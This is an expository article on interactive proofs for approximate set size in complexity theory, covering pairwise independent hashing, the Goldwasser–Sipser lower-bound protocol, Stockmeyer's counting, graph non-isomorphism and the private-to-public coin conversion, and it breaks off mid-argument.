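# Proving that a set is large or small: interactive protocols for approximate counting

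## The counting problem, the two parties and what the verifier can do

Approximate counting means estimating the size of a finite set to within a constant factor when the set is too large to list but a computer can quickly check whether any given element belongs to it. The problem is studied in complexity theory, a branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory and communication they require. In an interactive protocol for approximate counting, a powerful computer, the prover, makes a claim about the size of the set. Because the prover may give false answers, a much weaker computer, the verifier, sends it randomly chosen challenges and uses the replies to decide whether to accept the claim.

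Proving that a set is large and proving that it is small require different protocols. Holenstein and Künzler (2013), in *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities*, trace the protocol for large sets to Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser in 1986. For small sets, they cite Lance Fortnow's 1987 protocol, which works only if the verifier holds a random element of the set that the prover does not know.

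### One set, two claims

Take a logical formula in 40 variables, each of which can be true or false. There are 2⁴⁰ ways to set the variables, about 1.1 trillion, and some of these assignments make the formula true. Call the set of those satisfying assignments S. Checking one assignment is quick. Checking all of them at a million per second takes nearly 13 days, which is tedious but possible; with 100 variables it takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. (Forty variables just keep the arithmetic readable. According to *Approximate Model Counting* (2023), the best approximate counting program routinely handles problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, though no program is known to be fast on every formula.)

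Let K be 2³⁰, roughly a billion. The prover might claim that S has at least K elements, or that it has at most K.

Proving "at least K" differs from proving "at most K" even when K is small. If the prover claims at least 50 satisfying assignments, it can send 50 different ones for the verifier to check. This is why Sudan and Glasser (2007) treat the "at least" problem as hard only for large K. The same list doesn't show that there are at most 50, because the prover may have left some out.

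### Prover, verifier and coins

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, give the prover unlimited resources and the verifier limited ones. The usual limit is running time polynomial in the length of the input. The verifier may toss coins, and two numbers then describe how good a protocol is:

- Completeness is the chance that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover follows the protocol.
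- Soundness is a bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. The bound has to hold against every strategy, including ones that nobody has thought of.

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, require completeness of at least 2/3 and soundness of at most 1/3, while Hirsch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, uses 3/4 and 1/4. The choice hardly matters, because the parties can run many copies of a public-coin protocol in parallel and take the majority result. Babai and Moran (1988) show that k copies reduce an error of 1/3 to below 0.943ᵏ, so 235 copies bring it under one in a million.

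A verifier that tosses no coins gains nothing from interaction over an ordinary written proof, because the prover could predict every question, write out the whole conversation in advance and send it as one message. It also matters whether the prover sees the coins. Arora and Barak describe a woman who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Her friend tosses a coin out of her sight, uses the result to arrange two cups and asks which is which. If she cannot tell the drinks apart, she answers correctly in all of 50 rounds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. If she could see the coin, she could pass without tasting anything. Coins hidden from the prover, like her friend's, are called private coins. With public coins, the prover sees each toss as soon as the verifier makes it, but not before, and the verifier's messages consist only of the tosses.

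### NP, coNP, AM and the polynomial hierarchy

Four names from complexity theory recur in the arguments about what such protocols can and cannot do.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a verifier can check quickly. One example is deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment is the certificate. coNP is the class whose no-answers have such certificates. It includes deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. AM, short for Arthur–Merlin, is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a proof in two messages, in which the verifier (Arthur) sends public random coins and the prover (Merlin) replies. Babai and Moran show that allowing any larger fixed number of messages does not enlarge the class.

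The polynomial hierarchy adds further levels above NP and coNP by alternating "there is" with "for all". A typical second-level question is whether there is a y such that, for every z, some quickly checkable condition holds. Most complexity theorists expect each level to contain problems that the level below lacks. If one level equalled the next, all higher levels would equal it too, and the hierarchy would "collapse" to that level. A proof that something is impossible "unless the hierarchy collapses" is therefore strong evidence, though not an unconditional proof. The result of this kind needed most often is that if AM contained coNP, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved it, and Babai and Moran rederive it in a few lines.

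### Why the claims are approximate

That theorem rules out short proofs of exact claims, even in the "at least" direction. The 40-variable formula has exactly 2⁴⁰ falsifying assignments if it is unsatisfiable, and at most 2⁴⁰ − 1 otherwise. A two-message public-coin protocol that could distinguish these two cases for formulas of any length would prove unsatisfiability, and so put coNP inside AM.

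Exact counting is harder than approximate counting even without a prover. Trevisan (2010) compares the two in *Counting Problems*. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, a machine that counted satisfying assignments exactly could answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy. Approximate counting needs only randomness and the ability to solve NP problems, which places it no higher than the hierarchy's third level. It is still not easy, because a good approximation distinguishes zero satisfying assignments from one and so would decide whether a formula is satisfiable (Rubinfeld and Dour, 2026).

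The verifier can get around this obstacle if the number of messages may grow with the number of variables. Interactive proofs then exist for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial memory, including exact counting, since a computer can run through the assignments one at a time and keep a tally. The known protocols of this kind use the algebraic form of the formula, so they need more than a membership test.

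Short protocols leave a gap between the sizes the verifier should accept and those it should reject. In the "at least" direction, the verifier should accept with high probability if |S| ≥ K and reject with high probability if |S| ≤ K/2. In the "at most" direction, it should accept with high probability if |S| ≤ K and reject with high probability if |S| ≥ 2K. For sizes in between, the verifier may accept or reject. For example, if the prover claims that a set has at least 2³⁰ elements when it has 0.8 × 2³⁰, the claim is false, but the verifier may still accept it.

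The factor of 2 is a convention. Sudan and Glasser work with a gap of 10n², where n is the number of bits in an element; for n = 40 that is 16,000. Babai and Moran need only a gap of 1 + ε, for any fixed positive ε. The two requirements are closer than they look, because taking the product of a set with itself enough times turns a small gap into a large one.

Sᵗ is the set of all lists of t elements of S, repeats allowed, so it has |S|ᵗ elements. To test whether a list is in Sᵗ, the verifier tests whether each of its t entries is in S. A list of t independent random elements of S is a random element of Sᵗ. If S is the solution set of a formula, Sᵗ is the solution set of t copies of the formula joined by "and", each copy with fresh variables. If |S| is either at least K or at most K/2, then |Sᵗ| is either at least Kᵗ or at most Kᵗ/2ᵗ, so the gap grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2ᵗ.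 For example, with t = 10, deciding whether S has 2³⁰ or 2²⁹ elements becomes deciding whether S¹⁰ has 2³⁰⁰ or 2²⁹⁰.

So a protocol that works only when the gap is wide is enough. The required gap, 10n², grows with the product because a list of t elements has n = 40t bits, but it grows like t², while the available gap, 2ᵗ, grows much faster. At t = 24, the available gap is about 16.8 million and the protocol requires 9.2 million.

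Taking copies improves estimates in the same way. If a procedure estimates |Sᵗ| to within a factor c, the t-th root of its output estimates |S| to within the t-th root of c. *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* (2023) derives a factor of 16 for an early counting algorithm by Larry Stockmeyer, and running that algorithm on 30 copies would bring the factor below 1.1. But this does not make exact counting feasible, because widening the gap between 2⁴⁰ − 1 and 2⁴⁰ to a factor of 2 takes more than 700 billion copies.

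### What the verifier can get hold of

The verifier wants to know the size of a set S. It can get access to S in three ways, and nearly every result about proofs of set size depends on which one applies.

With a **membership test**, the verifier can check whether any candidate element lies in S, sometimes using a short certificate from the prover. For the formula, this means plugging in the assignment. The test alone lets the verifier estimate the size of S by drawing random candidates and counting how many belong. If S has 2³⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ assignments, one draw in 1,024 succeeds on average, and some tens of thousands of draws give a decent estimate. The verifier can then check a claim that S is large or small without the prover. Sampling becomes impractical when S is sparse. Aaronson, Kothari and colleagues (2019), in *Quantum Lower Bounds for Approximate Counting via Laurent Polynomials*,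 note that a classical algorithm with only a membership test needs on the order of N/|S| tests, where N is the number of candidates. For 2¹⁰⁰ solutions in 300 variables, that is 2²⁰⁰ tests.

Adding a prover that sends a single message and never hears from the verifier does not make the experiment feasible. Aaronson and colleagues prove this for the task of telling |S| ≥ 2w from |S| ≤ w, where the prover argues for the larger size. Either the message has length at least proportional to w, or the verifier still makes on the order of √(N/w) tests. This holds even if the message is a quantum state and the verifier has a quantum computer. With w = 2¹⁰⁰ and N = 2³⁰⁰, both bounds are about 2¹⁰⁰. They do not apply to the public-coin protocol for large sets, because there the prover sees the verifier's coins before sending its message.

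**Random samples.** The verifier may instead receive uniformly random elements of S. It can't easily find these with a membership test if S is sparse, because a random candidate is almost never in S. Aaronson and colleagues cite two kinds of set with good sampling algorithms: the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph (the ways to pair every vertex on one side with a vertex on the other along edges) and the grid points inside a high-dimensional convex body. The verifier learns almost nothing about the size of S from one sample. It can learn more from repeats, since any two samples coincide with probability 1/|S|, but for a set of 2³⁰ elements it needs around 46,000 samples to expect one repeat.

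Sampling does lead to counting for formulas, under a stronger assumption. Rubinfeld and Dour describe the method. It estimates from samples what fraction of the solutions give the first variable its more common value, then fixes the variable to that value. It repeats this for each remaining variable, drawing fresh samples from the solutions that remain. One solution is left at the end, so |S| is 1 divided by the product of the fractions. The method needs a trustworthy sampler for every partly filled-in formula along the way, and for general formulas such a sampler is as hard to build as an approximate counter. The prover's own samples can't replace it, because a prover that wants S to look small can draw all of them from the same thousand elements. Even one sample from another source can be valuable if the prover has not seen it, and the protocol for small sets relies on such a sample.

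**The code of a sampler.** Here the verifier holds a program f that turns a string of random bits, the seed, into an output, and the set consists of all outputs that f can produce. Its size is the support size of f's output distribution. Holenstein and Künzler describe distributions of this form. Code is more useful to the verifier than samples because the verifier can run f as often as it likes and keep the seeds secret, and a seed r is proof that f(r) is a possible output. The verifier can also test whether a given seed leads to an output x, so finding the probability of x amounts to finding the size of a set of seeds. But the code does not give uniform samples of the outputs. An output that comes from half of all seeds and one that comes from a single seed each add 1 to the support size, yet the verifier will practically never see the second. Running f on random seeds samples the set uniformly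 only when the distribution is flat, meaning that every possible output has the same probability.

### Hashing a set down to a manageable size

The protocols for proving that a set is large and for proving that it is small both use random hash functions, which map long strings to short ones. Let h map n-bit strings to k-bit strings. A random choice of h is pairwise independent if, for any two different inputs x and x′ and any outputs y and y′, the chance that h(x) = y and h(x′) = y′ both hold is exactly 2⁻²ᵏ. Each output is then uniformly random, and knowing h(x) doesn't help predict h(x′).

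Beame and Ré (2004), in *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games*, build such a function from a random matrix. They choose each bit of a k × n matrix A and a k-bit string v by coin toss, and set h(x) = Ax + v, with all arithmetic modulo 2. Each output bit is the parity of a random subset of the bits of x, flipped if the corresponding bit of v is 1.

Two different fixed inputs x and x′ collide with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The string v cancels, so h(x) = h(x′) exactly when A sends the difference d = x + x′ to zero. For example, if x = 1011 and x′ = 0110, then d = 1101, and a row (r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) of A sends d to zero when r₁ + r₂ + r₄ is even, which holds for 8 of the 16 possible rows. With k = 2, both rows must satisfy this condition, and they are independent, so the chance of a collision is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In general, any nonzero d has a 1 in some position, and the coin flip in that column makes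 the parity even with probability 1/2 whatever the other coins show, so all k rows send d to zero with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

Full pairwise independence requires h(x) = y and h(x′) = y′ to hold together with probability 2⁻²ᵏ. They do when A sends d to y + y′, which again has probability 2⁻ᵏ, and v is the one choice out of 2ᵏ that makes h(x) equal to y. Without v, the all-zero string would always map to zero, and the definition would fail for that input.

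Pairwise independence is weaker than full independence, as a small example in *Pairwise Independence and Derandomization* (Luby and Wigderson, 2005) shows. Two coin tosses give two bits, and a third bit is their sum modulo 2. Any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the third. This weaker requirement allows a function short enough to send in a message. For n = 40 and k = 30, the matrix and v take 1,230 bits, while a table of completely random outputs would take about 4 terabytes. Luby and Wigderson also give a construction that needs only 2n bits, here 80.

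Pairwise independence is enough for counting. Fix one output value and let Z be the number of elements of S that h maps to it. The average of Z is |S|/2ᵏ, and Holenstein and Künzler calculate from pairwise independence alone that its variance is smaller than that average. Suppose S has 2¹⁰⁰ elements and k is 90. Then Z averages 1,024, and by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, Z differs from 1,024 by 256 or more with probability at most 1/64. If S had only 2⁹⁹ elements, the average would be 512. The verifier therefore only has to tell about 1,024 elements from about 512. It cannot feasibly find these elements itself, but it can easily check any that the prover sends, so the prover can withhold elements but cannot add false ones.

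## From hashing to a public proof that a set is large, 1979 to 1986

Random hash functions came out of work on data storage. In *Universal Classes of Hash Functions*, Carter and Wegman (1979) wanted a program to store and retrieve any collection of records quickly. No fixed hash function achieves this, because some collection of records will always map to the same slot. Their program instead picks its function at random from a suitable family. Its expected running time is linear in the number of requests for every sequence of inputs, since the average is over the functions, not over the inputs. A verifier needs the same kind of guarantee because it doesn't control the structure of the set S.

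The counting arguments use pairwise independence, which dates from the same year. It is the k = 2 case of k-independent hashing, which Wegman and Carter introduced at a conference in 1979, according to *Simple Tabulation, Fast Expanders, Double Tabulation, and High Independence*.

The Indian Institute of Science's *Computational Complexity Theory* lectures use a family whose functions take fewer bits to send than a random matrix. The functions treat n-bit strings as elements of a finite field of size 2ⁿ, where strings can be added, multiplied and divided under the usual rules of arithmetic. Each function has the form h(x) = ax + b, with a and b drawn at random from the field. For two different inputs x and x′ and any outputs y and y′, the equations ax + b = y and ax′ + b = y′ have exactly one solution, a = (y − y′)/(x − x′) and b = y − ax. So one of the 2²ⁿ pairs (a, b) gives both outputs,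 as the definition requires. Keeping only the first m bits of the output preserves this property.

### Sipser: hash functions that measure a set

Michael Sipser's 1983 paper *A Complexity Theoretic Approach to Randomness* turned hashing into a way to measure the size of sets. Jeřábek (2008) clearly explains Sipser's central lemma in *Approximate counting by hashing in bounded arithmetic*.

Suppose a set X of n-bit strings has at most s elements, and choose t so that 2ᵗ is at least 2s. A t × n matrix of bits separates an element x of X if it sends no other element of X to the same t-bit string as x. If we draw the matrix at random, any particular other element collides with x with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the matrix fails to separate x with probability below 1/2. If we draw t matrices independently, all of them fail to separate x with probability below 2⁻ᵗ. The expected number of elements that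 none of the matrices separates is therefore below 1, so some choice of t matrices includes, for every element of X, a matrix that separates it.

The elements that one matrix separates all have different images, so one matrix can separate at most 2ᵗ elements, and t matrices can separate at most t × 2ᵗ. With s = 1,000 we can take t = 11. Some set of 11 matrices then separates all of X if X has at most 1,000 elements, but no set of 11 matrices can do so if X has more than 11 × 2¹¹ = 22,528.

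The prover could send the 11 matrices as a certificate that a set is small, but a verifier that can only check individual elements could not verify it. The matrices fail if X contains an element x and elements y₁, …, y₁₁, each different from x, such that yᵢ collides with x under the i-th matrix for every i. To accept the certificate, the verifier would have to know that no such list exists, which is a coNP question. The full statement, "there are matrices such that, for every list, …", is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

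The same lemma works much better for showing that X is large. The verifier sends 11 random matrices and asks for such a list. If X has more than 22,528 elements, the prover can always find one. If X has at most 1,000, one exists with probability below 1/2. The verifier only checks 12 elements and 11 collisions. Babai and Moran credit Sipser with the idea of using hashing to show that a set is large, as does Lance Fortnow in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* (1987).

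A gap of 22 is crude, but products narrow it. Eight copies of X are enough to tell 1,000 elements from 2,000.

### Stockmeyer: counting with an oracle

Larry Stockmeyer presented *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* at the same 1983 conference. As Fortnow (2005) recounts in *Beyond NP*, Leslie Valiant had shown in 1979 that counting the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Many researchers then hoped to find a good approximation instead, but the early algorithms had either high variance or long running times. Stockmeyer used Sipser's ideas to address all counting problems of this kind at once.

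His algorithms use an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that correctly answers any question of a given type in one step. A deterministic algorithm with an oracle for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy approximates the count to within a factor of 1 + 1/q in polynomial time, where q can be any polynomial in the input length. A randomised algorithm needs only an NP oracle.

One version with the NP oracle tests, for each k, whether S has at least 2ᵏ⁺¹ elements or at most 2ᵏ. The algorithm draws a random pairwise independent function into k − 5 bits and asks the oracle whether at least 48 elements of S hash to zero. (For k up to 5, it can ask directly whether S contains 2ᵏ⁺¹ different elements.) On average, 64 elements hash to zero if S has 2ᵏ⁺¹ elements, and 32 if it has 2ᵏ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answer is wrong with probability at most 1/4 for the larger set and 1/8 for the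 smaller, and repetition reduces both error probabilities. The algorithm runs through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the value of k at which the answers change from yes to no gives the size of S to within a factor of 2.

Dell and Lapinskas (2017), in *Fine-grained reductions*, call the Sipser–Stockmeyer result foundational and prove a counterpart for problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms, such as 3SUM. For these problems, the question is how little extra time approximate counting can take compared with deciding whether any solution exists.

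Suppose a prover that may lie replaces the oracle. If the answer is yes, the prover can send the 48 elements for the verifier to check, but if the answer is no, listing the elements that hash to zero does not prove it, because the prover can leave some out. So only the half of Stockmeyer's algorithm that shows sets to be large still works with an untrusted prover.

### Babai: a prover whom nobody trusts

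László Babai introduced the untrusted prover in this form in 1985, in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*. The title refers to problems about groups of matrices over finite fields. Given a few matrices, we want to know how many different matrices we can make by multiplying them, or whether a certain matrix cannot be made that way. In 1988, Babai and Moran knew of no short certificates for such claims. Approximate lower bounds on set sizes, proved by hashing, could replace complicated arguments about groups or unproven hypotheses.

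Babai wanted to enlarge NP as little as possible, so Arthur sends only his coin tosses. At the same conference, Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed interactive proofs with private coins, hoping to capture as many provable statements as possible. A year later, Goldwasser and Sipser showed that the two systems are equally powerful, and their proof relies on a public-coin protocol for showing that a set is large. Most textbooks name the protocol after Goldwasser and Sipser, though Babai and Moran report that Babai had already used hashing for the same purpose in 1985.

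Babai and Moran point out a practical advantage of public coins. A private-coin proof convinces only the person who tossed the coins, unlike an ordinary written proof, which also convinces later readers. With public coins, if everybody agrees on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, that string can replace Arthur's message, and Merlin's reply can then convince later readers too. This works only for two-message proofs, and only if Merlin could not foresee the string when he made his claim.

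### The set lower-bound protocol

The prover claims that S, a set of n-bit strings, has at least K elements. The verifier picks the whole number m for which 2ᵐ⁻² ≤ K ≤ 2ᵐ⁻¹ (if K is a power of 2, there are two such numbers and the smaller is better). There are then between 2K and 4K possible m-bit strings. The steps, as in *Lecture 20* (2025), from a university course on complexity, are these:

1. The verifier draws a random function h from a pairwise independent family, with n-bit inputs and m-bit outputs, and a random m-bit target y. It sends both to the prover.
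2. The prover looks for an x in S with h(x) = y and sends it, along with a certificate of membership if the verifier needs one.
3. The verifier accepts if x is in S and h(x) = y.

Write p for |S|/2ᵐ, and suppose that p is at most 1. A prover that searches thoroughly succeeds exactly when some element of S hashes to y, and the probability of that satisfies

p − p²/2 ≤ Pr[some x in S has h(x) = y] ≤ p.

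The upper bound follows from the union bound. Each element of S hashes to y with probability 2⁻ᵐ, and the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of these probabilities, |S| × 2⁻ᵐ = p.

For the lower bound, let Z be the number of elements of S that hash to y. The sum p counts an outcome with Z = 2 twice, so we subtract a correction for pairs of elements that both hash to y. There are Z(Z − 1)/2 such pairs, and Z − Z(Z − 1)/2 equals 0, 1, 1, 0 for Z = 0, 1, 2, 3 and is negative for larger Z. Its average is therefore at most the probability that Z is at least 1. This is the first step of the inclusion–exclusion formula. The average of Z is p. S has fewer than |S|²/2 pairs, and by pairwise independence both elements of a given pair hash to y with probability 2⁻²ᵐ, so the average number of pairs that do is below p²/2.

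If S has more than K elements, the lower bound applies to any K of them, and the others can only give the prover more chances. Let p now be K/2ᵐ, which lies between 1/4 and 1/2. The prover succeeds with probability at least p − p²/2 if S has at least K elements, and at most p/2 if S has at most K/2. The difference is at least p(1 − p)/2, which is between 3/32 and 1/8 for p in this range. The choice of m matters because if 2ᵐ were close to K, both bounds would be close to 1/2 and would not separate the two cases. If 2ᵐ were much larger than 4K, both probabilities would be tiny and the verifier would need many more rounds to tell them apart.

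### What the two random choices do

*Lecture 20* derives the upper bound from the randomness of the target y, without using any property of the function h. Whatever h is, the images of S cover at most |S| of the 2ᵐ strings, so a random y is one of them with probability at most p. A cheating prover would therefore gain nothing by choosing h, since a bad choice can only shrink the image of S. Babai and Moran's version of the protocol relies on this by having Merlin send a matrix first. Arthur then draws random targets, and Merlin has to supply preimages.

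Pairwise independence protects the honest prover. Without it, h might crowd a large set onto a few strings, and the random target would usually miss them all. (The Indian Institute of Science lectures fix the target at the all-zero string. That saves m bits, but then both bounds rest on the randomness of h.)

Showing the prover all the coins does no harm here, although it would ruin the Coke and Pepsi test. The upper bound holds even for a prover that knows h and y and searches all of S, because it limits how often a suitable element exists. When none exists, the prover has no valid element to send. However, both S and K must be fixed before the verifier tosses its coins, or the prover could pick a set that happens to hit the target.

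### What it costs: 1,000 elements against 500

When K = 1,000, m is 11 and there are 2,048 possible targets. If S has 1,000 elements, then p = 0.488 and a single round succeeds with probability at least 0.488 − 0.119 = 0.369. If S has 500 elements, it succeeds with probability at most 500/2,048 = 0.244.

The verifier learns little from one round, so it runs many with fresh coins and counts the successes. All the rounds can go into the same two messages. The prover then sees every challenge before answering any, but this doesn't help it, because whether a round has a solution depends only on that round's coins.

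The verifier sets its threshold halfway between the two probabilities, at 0.307, about 0.0625 from each. By Hoeffding's bound, the success rate over N independent rounds falls on the wrong side of a threshold at distance δ from the success probability with probability at most exp(−2Nδ²). About 590 rounds are therefore enough to limit the chance of error to 1%. Over those rounds, a set of 1,000 elements produces at least 218 successes on average, and a set of 500 produces at most 144. The verifier accepts if it counts at least 181.

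The protocol has little use for a set this small, since the prover could send 1,000 elements outright. But the number of rounds hardly depends on K. For K = 2³⁰, the verifier sets m = 31, the two probabilities become 3/8 and 1/4, and 590 rounds are again enough. With 40-bit elements, the replies total at most 3 kilobytes, while a complete list would take more than 5 gigabytes.

The verifier can achieve the same error in a single round by using the product S¹⁵, the set of lists of 15 elements of S. This product has 10⁴⁵ elements if S has 1,000, and 32,768 times fewer if S has 500. The wider gap lets the verifier use a shorter target, so that many lists hash to it when the claim is true. With m = 142, about 179 lists hash to the target on average if S has 1,000 elements. The variance is below the mean, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that no list hashes to the target is less than 1/179,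 or about 0.6%. If S has 500 elements, the average is 179/32,768, so the union bound limits the prover's chance of success to about 0.55%.

For 40-bit elements the two methods compare as follows:

| | 590 rounds on S | One round on S¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's message | about 53,700 bits | about 1,340 bits |
| Prover's reply | at most 23,600 bits | 600 bits |
| Membership tests | at most 590 | 15 |
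| Prover's search in each round | 1,000 elements | 10⁴⁵ lists |

Using the product saves the verifier a lot of work, but it requires more computation than any real prover could do. Trying lists one by one would take about 2¹⁴² attempts, and the obvious shortcut, matching a first half of the list against a second half, still means handling more than 10²¹ partial lists. The theory doesn't count this work because it gives the prover unlimited resources. If the prover is an actual computer, repetition is the better choice.

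### Making a true claim almost certain to pass

Fortnow describes a variant, which he credits to Goldwasser and Sipser, in which an honest prover almost never fails. The verifier sends r hash functions with m-bit outputs and r² targets, and the prover wins if it finds an x in S that at least one of the functions maps to at least one of the targets. Fortnow requires r to be larger than both m and 8. The verifier then accepts with probability at least 1 − 2^(−r/8) if S has at least 2ᵐ elements, and with probability at most r³/d if S has at most 2ᵐ/d elements.

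The second bound also follows from the union bound. There are r × r² = r³ combinations of a function and a target, and each gives the prover a chance of at most 1/d.

The first follows from the basic protocol. If we take 2ᵐ elements of S, then p = 1 and a random target has a solution with probability at least 1/2. The image of S under a random function therefore covers, on average, at least half of all m-bit strings. Since no image can cover more than all of them, at least a third of the functions have images that cover a quarter or more. The probability that none of the r functions has such an image is at most (2/3)ʳ. If one does, the probability that all r² targets miss its image is at most (3/4)^(r²), which is negligible. The sum of these two probabilities is well below Fortnow's bound, and the argument holds even when r does not exceed m.

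With 12 functions and 144 targets, for example, an honest prover fails with probability below 0.8%. This weakens the soundness bound by a factor of 12³ = 1,728, but taking 18 copies of S, for a gap of 2¹⁸, keeps a cheating prover's chance of success below 0.7%. At this level of error, one function on S¹⁵ does just as well with fewer copies. The extra functions reduce the number of copies needed when the honest prover's failure rate must be very small. To push that rate below 2⁻⁴⁰, a single function needs an average of 2⁴⁰ solutions, and restoring soundness then takes 40 additional copies. With 69 functions, the soundness bound weakens by a factor of 69³, which takes about 19 additional copies to offset.

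Sudan and Oshman (2009), in *Advanced Complexity Theory*, present a version with more messages. The verifier sends several hash functions, the prover answers with a list of m-bit strings called shifts, and the verifier draws its target only after receiving them. The prover may add any one of its shifts to the target before looking for a preimage. If the image of S under some function covers at least an eighth of the m-bit strings, about 5.2m well-chosen shifts of that image cover every possible target, so the prover always succeeds. If S is too small, the shifted images leave most targets uncovered. Sudan's lectures use a gap of 10n² because the gap has to allow for the number of functions times the number of shifts.

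### Two graphs that are not the same

The best-known application is proving that two graphs are not isomorphic. Two graphs on n vertices are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one turns it into the other. The relabelling is a short certificate of isomorphism, but nobody knows an equally short certificate of non-isomorphism. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson had found an interactive proof of non-isomorphism that depends on a hidden coin, and the set lower-bound protocol gives one in which the coins can be public.

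We want a set that is twice as large when the graphs are not isomorphic as when they are. A first attempt is the set of all graphs on the same n vertices that are isomorphic to G₁ or G₂. If neither graph has any symmetry, each has n! different relabelled copies, so the set has n! elements when the graphs are isomorphic and 2 × n! when they are not. A graph with symmetry has fewer copies, so the set may not double in size. For example, a triangle has only one labelled copy, while a path on three vertices has three, one for each choice of the middle vertex. The set therefore has 4 elements for a triangle and a path, and 3 for two paths.

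The remedy is to count each copy together with its symmetries. An automorphism of a graph H is a relabelling that leaves H unchanged, including the one that moves nothing. Let S be the set of pairs (H, π) in which H is isomorphic to G₁ or G₂ and π is an automorphism of H. If a graph has k automorphisms, its n! relabellings produce each copy k times, so it has n!/k different copies. Each copy also has k automorphisms, which makes exactly n! pairs. For example, the triangle has 1 copy with 6 automorphisms and the path has 3 copies with 2 each, so both give 6 pairs. S therefore has 2 × n! elements if G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic and n! if they are.

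The verifier now runs the protocol with K = 2 × n!. In each round the prover sends a pair (H, π) and, as a certificate, a relabelling that turns G₁ or G₂ into H. The verifier checks the relabelling, checks that π leaves H unchanged, and checks the hash. For graphs with 100 vertices, S has around 10¹⁵⁸ elements and the targets are 527 bits long. About 620 rounds reduce the error to 1%, which is hardly more than the number needed to distinguish 1,000 elements from 500.

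The Indian Institute of Science lectures restate this as a randomized way to turn a pair of graphs into a formula. Once the verifier has tossed its coins, whether there is a reply it would accept is an NP question, which can be converted quickly into a formula. The formula is satisfiable with probability at least 2/3 if the graphs are not isomorphic, and unsatisfiable with probability at least 2/3 if they are. Any program good enough at finding satisfying assignments could therefore play the prover.

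The proof also implies that graph isomorphism is probably not one of the hardest, or NP-complete, problems in NP. *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) explains that if it were, every NP problem would reduce to it, so every coNP problem would reduce to non-isomorphism. AM would then contain coNP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Computer scientists could conclude this decades before Babai found a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism in 2015. His algorithm takes time exp(O((log n)³)), only a little more than polynomial.

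Babai and Moran prove non-isomorphism by a different count, which requires showing that a set is small. Let X and Y be connected graphs with a and b automorphisms, and let Z be the graph consisting of both side by side, with c automorphisms. If X and Y are not isomorphic, every automorphism of Z rearranges each part separately, so c = ab. If they are isomorphic, an automorphism can also swap the parts, so c = 2ab. To prove non-isomorphism, the prover must show that a and b are large and that c is small, each to within a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The protocol proves the lower bounds on a and b directly. For c, Babai and Moran use the fact that Z has exactly N!/c different labelled copies, where N is its number of vertices, so a lower bound on the number of copies gives an upper bound on c.

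The conversion works because the product of the two counts is known in advance. For a formula in 300 variables, we know a sum instead, since the numbers of satisfying and falsifying assignments add up to 2³⁰⁰. The protocol can't use this sum to prove that there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ satisfying assignments. The prover would have to show that there are at least 2³⁰⁰ − 2¹⁰⁰ falsifying ones, but doubling the number of satisfying assignments changes that number by only about one part in 2²⁰⁰, which is far too small a difference for the protocol to detect.

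## Replacing private coins by public ones, 1986 and after

Goldwasser and Sipser built the set lower-bound protocol to prove that if a problem has an interactive proof with private coins and Q rounds, it also has one with public coins and Q + 2 rounds. A round is a message from the verifier followed by the prover's reply.

Babai calls the result surprising in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* and states it without the extra rounds. Babai and Moran had shown that, for t ≥ 2, any problem with a public-coin proof of 2t messages also has one of t messages. Applying this once or twice removes the extra messages.

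### Why hidden coins seemed necessary

In the original interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, relabels its vertices at random and sends the result, H, to the prover. The prover has to name the graph that H came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, H is isomorphic to only one of them, and a powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, H is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover is right half the time. The coin toss must stay secret because a prover who saw it could always answer correctly, even if the graphs were isomorphic.

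The conversion changes what the prover must show, rather than replaying this conversation with the coins exposed. Instead of passing one random test, the prover shows that it would pass for a large number of the verifier's possible coin strings.

In the earlier example of the triangle and the three-vertex path, the verifier has 12 equally likely coin strings (2 choices of graph times 6 relabellings). Six strings produce the triangle's only labelled copy, and two produce each of the path's three labelled copies, so the prover can answer correctly for all 12. If both graphs are paths, the verifier can send three different messages, each produced by two strings for each graph. Any answer to a message is correct for two of its four strings, so the prover is correct for 6 of the 12. The number of strings for which the prover can answer correctly is half as large when the graphs are isomorphic,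 and a lower-bound protocol can detect that difference.

### The two-message case

The prover has to commit to a reply when it knows only the verifier's message. We therefore cannot simply run the lower-bound protocol on the set of coin strings for which some reply makes the verifier accept, because the prover would then choose its reply knowing the coins. Even for two paths, all 12 coin strings have an acceptable reply, which is the graph that the verifier picked.

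Suppose the verifier tosses ℓ coins, sends a message α and receives a reply β. Let A(α, β) be the set of coin strings that make the verifier send α and then accept β, and let A(α) be the largest of these sets over all replies β. The sum of the sizes of A(α) over all messages α is the number of coin strings for which the best possible prover succeeds. If the original protocol has completeness 1 and soundness s, this sum is 2^ℓ for a true claim and at most s × 2^ℓ for a false one.

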